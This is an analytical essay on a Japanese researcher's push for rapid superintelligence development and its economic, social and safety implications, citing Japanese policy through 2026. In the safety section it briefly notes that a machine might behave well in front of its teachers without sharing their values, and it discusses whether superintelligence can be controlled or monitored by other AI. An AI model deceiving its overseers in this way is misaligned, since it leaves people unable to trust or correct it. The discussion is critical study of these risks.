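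Matsuda did not leave the job to the ministries because he expected governments, bureaucrats and large companies to be of little use in a coming economic crisis. He told University Journal that he expected this crisis to be the next "black ship", the Japanese name for the American warships that arrived near Edo in 1853 and forced open a country that had kept itself almost closed for over two centuries. In the turmoil that followed, he said, the shogun, his officials and the feudal lords were of little use, and young people took charge. He thought equally talented people exist in quiet times too, but the established order holds them back.

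This is a good story about the 1860s, but it omits that the young men went on to build a strong central state with ministries. It is also a risky basis for a laboratory, because a crisis that discredits the authorities may also destroy the large amount of funding an exascale computer needs.

Japan had already tried something similar. In the 1980s its trade ministry ran the Fifth Generation computer project, a national attempt to build machines that reason. According to slides on the website of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it cost 57 billion yen and came just before AI's second "winter", when interest and money dried up. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, did the research with about forty gifted people, nearly all under 35, and they had more money than Matsuda was asking for. But they committed to logic programming, which turned out to be the wrong method. A small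 laboratory devoted to the neocortex would have run the same risk, though Matsuda could cite the project as proof that ministries choose badly.

Like Matsuda, Masakazu Kobayashi of the KDDI research institute wanted Japan to develop individual ability instead of giant projects, a view he gave in the 2015 collection from NIRA. In the same collection, Yutaka Matsuo argued that Japan still had a chance in the AI race.

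### Did anyone take up the plan?

There is no sign that any ministry adopted Matsuda's proposals, though officials were interested in the subject. In June 2015 Hiroguchi listed some of their activity. The communications ministry had been running a study group on the future of intelligent technology since February, and in May the trade ministry and its research institute AIST had devoted 80 per cent of a robotics programme to AI. In 2018 Tsukasa Makino, a researcher at the insurer Tokio Marine, lectured another of the communications ministry's groups on the singularity. The money went to established institutions, including the AIST centre that Matsuda had listed among Japan's hopes, and not to an independent laboratory for petit geniuses.

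His warning looked right almost at once. Japanese researchers led the world in computer Go in 2015, when programs still played at amateur level, according to slides on the website of the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Then DeepMind entered the field and overtook them within about a year. It published its victory over a professional in January 2016, the month Matsuda's book came out. IPA's *AI白書2019* ("AI White Paper 2019") told company managers that Japan was far behind the United States and China.

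The same victory gives some support to his plan for a small team. DeepMind's paper has twenty authors, which is within his range of ten to thirty, but they also had Google's computers.

The nearest thing to a trial of his plan was OpenAI, which started in San Francisco in December 2015 as an independent non-profit laboratory with about ten researchers. It later said it had received roughly 135 million dollars in donations, or about 15 billion yen, which is at most half of Matsuda's lowest total. Four people wrote the paper on its first GPT model, in 2018. But OpenAI had concluded in 2017 that AGI would take far more computing power than donors would pay for, and in 2019 it created a profit-making arm and accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft. A few gifted people on a budget like Matsuda's could find a method that worked, but they could not afford the computing power to carry it through.

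If Saito's computer had existed, it would have kept a Japanese team competitive for longer than one might expect. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, which an exascale machine would finish in four days at full speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or eight months at full speed, though real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of full speed. A training run ten times larger than GPT-4's would occupy the machine for more than six years even at full speed. The price was also optimistic, since Fugaku, which had less than half the speed, cost about 130 billion yen.

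Training costs then grew to exceed the other costs in Matsuda's plan. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars, which at the time was about what Matsuda had set aside to pay thirty people for fifteen years. The best evidence in his favor comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost 5.6 million dollars, slightly less than a year's pay for thirty petit geniuses. However, that figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments, staff and buying the chips, and well over a hundred people worked on the model.

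By 2022 Matsuo, a founder of the whole brain architecture group on which Matsuda had relied, favored a strategy close to the opposite of Matsuda's. In slides for a government tax panel, the Matsuo Lab advised against unwinnable plans that rely on AI alone. It said Japan should combine deep learning with fields where it is already strong, such as machinery, and spread its long-term research money thinly instead of concentrating it. Like Matsuda, the lab thought the young should lead, and it recommended that young people teach other young people.

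### Japan in 2025 and 2026

The Japanese state eventually started spending on AI. In May 2025 parliament passed a law to promote AI, which set up a headquarters under the prime minister and contains no fines. Kurihara (2026), in *AI Ethics*, described AI as a key national policy. For the year from April 2026 the trade ministry budgeted about 1.23 trillion yen for chips and AI, including 387 billion for domestic models, data and robotics. Newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government would put about 1 trillion yen over five years into a Japanese model, which a new company would develop with SoftBank and the Tokyo firm Preferred Networks. That is about thirty times the cost of Matsuda's plan, and the money would go through a ministry and a very large company.

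Japan now spends hundreds of times as much as Matsuda thought it did in 2015, but it has not closed the gap. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested around 60 trillion yen in 2025, mostly in data centres. That is about 50 times the trade ministry's entire budget for chips and AI, and about 150 times the part for models, data and robotics. Matsuda's ratio of 100 to 1 falls between the two. Japan also paid foreigners about 6.7 trillion yen more for digital services in 2024 than it earned from them. Japan is not a developing country, but this is the sort of dependence he was warning about.

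The developers of the best-known Japanese models are not trying to build the most capable ones. NTT's tsuzumi 2, released in October 2025, is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and NTT promotes its skill in Japanese, its low cost and the option for companies to keep their data in-house. One Tokyo laboratory, Sakana AI, is rather like the one Matsuda described. Llion Jones, one of the eight people at Google who in 2017 invented the design behind today's language models, founded it in 2023 with David Ha, another former Google researcher, and Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat. It raised 20 billion yen in November 2025, more than Matsuda's entire budget for people. Much of its early work was on cheap ways to combine models that others had trained.

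## What dangers did he see, and why did he want to go ahead?

Matsuda urged Japan to develop superintelligence quickly, although he thought machines might one day rule people or wipe them out. He accepted the risk because he did not believe industrial civilisation could survive for long without superintelligence.

### Collapse or transcendence

In his 2014 conference paper, Matsuda discussed resources before computers. He argued that fossil fuels and buried minerals had made humanity rich but would run out within decades as China and India developed. He called a sustainable society powered by renewable energy a dream. He wrote that the universe and human society are both dynamic systems and so cannot stand still, citing the Buddhist phrase *shogyō mujō*, meaning that all things are impermanent. He concluded that civilisation must either flourish or perish. In his view, by the end of the century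 people would either have fallen into a second Stone Age or become a "transcendent" humanity, with the singularity as the dividing line. He also allowed that humanity might die out.

Matsuda made the same case in the last chapter of his first book, starting from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems. Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT had simulated population, industry, food, pollution and resources, and in their standard run growth ended in collapse during the 21st century. When they added plentiful energy, recycling, pollution control and better harvests, growth still ended before 2100. They avoided collapse only when people in the simulation deliberately held population and industry steady. Matsuda accepted that growth was heading for collapse but dismissed this remedy. He could fairly object that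 their model left out machines that invent new technology faster and faster.

The chapter also covers the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe predators and prey. The number of prey, x, rises as they breed and falls as they are eaten, so dx/dt = ax − bxy. The number of predators, y, rises as they eat and falls as they die, so dy/dt = cxy − ky. If the prey is a stock of oil and the predator is industrial society, a is zero because oil does not breed, and x can only shrink. Society grows while x is above k/c, then declines towards nothing, much as Matsuda feared. But if the resource renews itself, a is greater than zero, and the equations have a steady state at x = k/c and y = a/b, where neither number changes.

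A dynamic system can stay steady, at least for a while. The Sun, an example from Matsuda's own field, has shone fairly steadily for more than four billion years on a finite supply of hydrogen. It won't last for ever, but a system that must end eventually can still last well past 2100. Sunlight also brings the Earth several thousand times as much energy as people use. The difficulties with renewable energy are equipment, metals and storage, and Matsuda would have needed figures on those to show that a sustainable society is impossible.

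Even someone certain of collapse might refuse his gamble, because a second Stone Age would at least leave survivors. It therefore matters a great deal how likely the machines are to kill everyone. Matsuda could reply that the survivors would never rebuild, because their ancestors had already dug up the easily mined fuel. By his dates, the singularity is due in 2045 and the collapse by 2100, so humanity could also delay ten or twenty years to make the machines safe and still be in time. He wanted to hurry because of the race between nations.

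### Machines that turn on people

Matsuda first described a military danger. In 2012 he wrote that if autonomous drones ever rebelled, people would have no way to resist them. By 2014 he was comparing American drones and combat robots to Skynet, the military network that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*, and saying that nobody could guarantee they would not malfunction. Malfunction is a more plausible fear than rebellion, because a machine can malfunction without wanting anything.

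In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("What Lies behind Fears of AI, and Coexistence between People and AI"), Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher who had spoken at the Singularity Salon, later used the stock market to show how it could happen. In his example, some trading programs sell when words like "terrorism" flood Twitter, and nearly all of them sell when prices fall fast enough. A burst of bad news sets off the first group, their sales push prices down, and the rest follow faster than any human could. Every program has done what its designer intended, yet together they have caused a crash. Kurihara worried about the same effect in swarms of weapons, and mentioned a Chinese state company's video of 119 drones gathering, scattering and surrounding a target. In his view, having a person control each weapon would not remove the problem, because the unexpected behavior comes from the group.

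Matsuda's most extreme scenario was Hugo de Garis's godlike machine. Matsuda's first book also covers how de Garis divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build such machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. De Garis expects the two sides to fight a war that kills billions before any such machine is built.

Matsuda himself expected something milder. In 2015 he thought people and superintelligence would coexist, with widening gaps between nations and between rich and poor. He also thought military and commercial motives made AI impossible to stop. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the 170 who answered gave, on average, a 52 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out well in the long run and a 31 per cent chance that it would turn out badly, including 18 per cent for an existential catastrophe. These are opinions about a technology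 that didn't exist yet, but they don't make coexistence look like a safe assumption.

### The third wave of unemployment

Matsuda considered job losses the most pressing effect of AI. In the 2014 paper he borrowed the term "technological unemployment" from the economist John Maynard Keynes and counted two earlier waves. The Industrial Revolution threw weavers and farmers out of work, and industrial robots displaced workers from the 1980s. He expected AI and robots to cause a third wave, which would reach average office workers as well as manual workers. He mentioned a forecast that half of existing jobs would be gone by the 2030s. This probably came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who in 2013 put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk. They estimated which jobs machines could do and did not try to predict how many people would lose their jobs.

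He knew the usual reply, that the earlier waves created plenty of new jobs. He answered that the third would come too fast, and that people who lost their jobs could not easily learn the skills for new ones. Keynes also stressed speed. He defined technological unemployment as what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, though he thought it would pass.

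Matsuda also considered the hopeful view that robots would make goods so cheap that nobody needed to work, as communists had once dreamed. He objected that under capitalism a few people were keeping the new wealth for themselves, and that reforming a social system is extremely difficult. Still, by 2015 he was proposing a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. He wanted people to live like the citizens of ancient Greece and Rome, spending their time on learning, sport and hobbies while machines did the work that slaves had done.

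Tomohiro Inoue, the economist on the 2017 panel, has another reason for basic income. Machines don't buy the goods they produce, so an economy that replaces its workers may also lose its customers. In *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("How People Will Work in the Society of 2050"), Inoue repeated his 2016 warning that demand could fall behind supply and cause a deflationary slump. He also cited a 2026 scenario by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, in which output grows while incomes shrink, which Citrini calls "ghost GDP".

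Inoue has suggested setting the payment at 70,000 yen a month per person. For Japan's population of about 123 million, that would cost roughly 100 trillion yen a year, nearly as much as the government's entire initial budget for 2025. Higher taxes would recover much of it from people who don't need it. Japan could afford the rest if general AI brings the rapid growth Inoue expects, but if jobs disappear without that growth, it would have to raise the money in a stagnant economy.

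Matsuda does not seem to have noticed a weakness in the ancient comparison. Most Athenian citizens worked for a living, and they had political power partly because the city needed them to row its warships and fight in its armies. People who live on the output of machines would have the leisure of a rich Athenian without that bargaining power.

So far the third wave has been patchy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but saw no clear drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also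 fell in jobs with little exposure. If AI caused the Stanford gap, Matsuda was right that it would reach offices, but companies seem to be cutting back on hiring beginners more than dismissing experienced staff. Lorry drivers, another of his examples, are still at work, and Japan has too few of them. The Japanese have called the shortage the "2024 problem" since a cap on drivers' overtime took effect that year.

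### An intelligence gap

By 2017 Matsuda had found a darker version of the same worry in the books of the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. His summary appears in *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"? (Part 1)* (Inoue, Saito and colleagues, 2017). According to this summary, some people will merge with superintelligence and become *Homo deus*, a godlike and immortal human, though perhaps only the rich will be able to afford it. Robots will replace the workers and soldiers whom states used to need, and everyone else will form a class with no economic or political use that the rulers will have to support.

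In the second half of the discussion, *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"? (Part 2)* (Inoue, Saito and colleagues, 2017), Matsuda explained why this would be worse than ordinary inequality. Bill Gates is vastly richer than an ordinary person, but he does not live a million times longer and is not a million times happier. If the rich could connect AI to their brains, they might live far longer and think far better than everyone else, a situation Matsuda called unbearable. He spoke of an IQ of 1000, which illustrates the gap but can't be taken literally, since IQ measures a person's place in the population and 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average.

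His solution was for the state to implant "basic intelligence" in newborn children whose parents wanted it, much as it vaccinates them. This would set a minimum, but the rich could still buy something better, and an implant from birth might be hopelessly out of date by the time the child started school. It would also put a government device in people's heads, a danger Matsuda knew about because he had discussed Big Brother in his first book. Jovan Reboredo of Singularity University liked the idea and thought it would make a fantastic business, although Matsuda was worried about rich people buying intelligence.

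Matsuda was cheerful about the prospect of Japan becoming a nation of a hundred million shut-ins. He told the panel that by 2045 people would probably be immortal unless they had an accident, so they would stay at home to avoid being hit by a car. Devices on or in their heads would simulate sight, hearing and touch, and could produce happiness by stimulating neurons directly. The remaining jobs would include designing virtual spaces. Inoue was less comfortable and suggested that humanity's last "real" debate could be about whether people should be allowed to spend their whole lives in virtual reality. Matsuda had already asked in his first book whether life in *The Matrix* would be so miserable. Perhaps it wouldn't, but the shut-ins, like Harari's useless class, would depend completely on whoever ran the machines.

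### A singularity without consciousness

When Kazunori Saito remarked in 2017 that many AI researchers did not expect a singularity, Matsuda mentioned a prominent Japanese researcher who wanted to ban general AI. Matsuda thought the researcher was poorly informed. He said that people fear a conscious general AI that dominates humanity, but that a general AI without consciousness could also bring about the singularity. He added that if Japan banned general AI, the United States, China and others would keep developing it.

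In 2014 Matsuda had treated consciousness as the great threshold. Dropping it made his forecast stronger, but it is a weak argument against a ban. A chess program beats its opponent without feeling hostility, and an AI in charge of a power station or an army could likewise do great harm if it pursued the wrong goal. If a singularity doesn't need consciousness, it faces one less obstacle, which is a reason to worry sooner.

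His point about other countries is better. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But this is an argument against a ban by Japan alone, or one that nobody can check. He did not discuss whether the leading countries could agree on a ban with inspections, which would be easier if building general AI required huge, conspicuous computers like the one he wanted for Japan.

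### Did he have a plan to keep it safe?

Matsuda offered no method for controlling a superintelligence in his 2012 article, his 2014 conference paper or his 2017 talk, and he called for neither regulation nor a pause. His *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (2014) opened the computing society's special feature in January 2015. Its Japanese title is a pun, since the words for "wonder" and "threat" are both pronounced *kyōi*. The topics he listed included the possible dangers of superintelligence, its types, current projects, and its social and political meaning. The personal opinion he announced was about politics.

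In *How to create a superintelligence*, Matsuda (2022) later predicted that a superintelligence would have huge political, economic and cultural effects, but the approaches he discussed were ways to build it. He proposed a dynamical Bayesian network, which handles evidence that changes over time, as the brain's master algorithm. He also saw "a glimpse of real human intelligence" in language models such as GPT-3, and thought the key was attention, the mechanism by which a model determines which other words matter for the one it is processing.

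He came closest to a safety plan when he suggested that an AI would learn its values from the people who raised it. This doesn't always work with children. A machine might also learn to behave well in front of its teachers without sharing their values, and he offered no way to tell the difference. The plan would be even harder to apply to the language models that impressed him in 2022, because they learn from the writing of millions of strangers before anyone starts to correct them.

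Hiroshi Yamakawa, Matsuda's ally in brain-inspired AI, has since made safety a central subject. In a 2024 symposium paper, Yamakawa argued that people may be unable to keep superintelligence under control. He also argued that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, is limited because it treats AI as a tool. He proposed "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligence respect each other's sovereignty and dignity. An AI modelled on the human brain could help the two sides trust each other, because it could think like a person at close to a superintelligence's speed. Brain-inspired AI was Matsuda's favourite approach, but he never gave it this purpose. However, mutual respect would last only as long as the stronger side wanted it to.

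Kurihara prefers to have AI monitor AI, and accepts that people will have less and less room to intervene. He insists that an AI with goals of its own must never be able to rewrite them. He agrees with Matsuda that development will not stop, because people always want more.

### Are the fears and hopes both misplaced?

Kurihara thinks many fears of AI come from its name and its appearance. Engineers can make an artificial heart because they know what a heart does, but there is no agreed specification for intelligence, so people fill the gap with science fiction. They see a robot vacuum cleaner or a robot dog moving, assume it has a mind, and imagine it might attack them. Present AI, he wrote, is an extension of the pocket calculator, and when jobs disappear, people using AI take them. But it makes little difference to a clerk who has lost her job whether AI or her employer took it. Kurihara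 does not name Matsuda, though few writers have relied on HAL and the Terminator as heavily as Matsuda did. By 2017, Matsuda himself was telling audiences to look beyond the Terminator.

Toru Nishigaki, a scholar of informatics, makes a deeper objection in his 2018 book *AI Genron*. As Yamamoto explains in *&lt;Book Review&gt; Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, Nishigaki holds that no machine is truly autonomous, because its designers set its rules and an outsider can in principle inspect them. A living thing changes its own rules to suit its surroundings, and an outsider cannot predict even how it will change them. Nishigaki also finds Kurzweil's singularity contradictory, because Kurzweil hopes to gain knowledge beyond the human by copying the imperfect human brain. He traces this hope to Western monotheism, with its creator god and its chosen people. He fears that the powerful will present the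 output of machines as an oracle and escape responsibility for the results.

Yamamoto's account presents Nishigaki's criticism as aimed at Kurzweil and does not mention Matsuda, but Matsuda's texts contain a reply to most of it. His singularity requires a machine that outperforms all people combined, which it can do without absolute knowledge or autonomy in Nishigaki's sense. Nobody could keep up with even an imperfect brain if it ran millions of times faster, in billions of copies. The religious explanation also fits Matsuda poorly. Although he wrote of humans creating a god, he argued for the singularity from the Buddhist principle that nothing lasts.

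This reply does not refute the warning about oracles, because that danger requires only that people believe the machine. Nishigaki concludes that AI should amplify human intelligence instead of replacing it, and Yamamoto agrees. Matsuda had recommended the same thing in 2014, but in 2017 he worried most about amplified humans, with AI connected to the brains of those who could pay.
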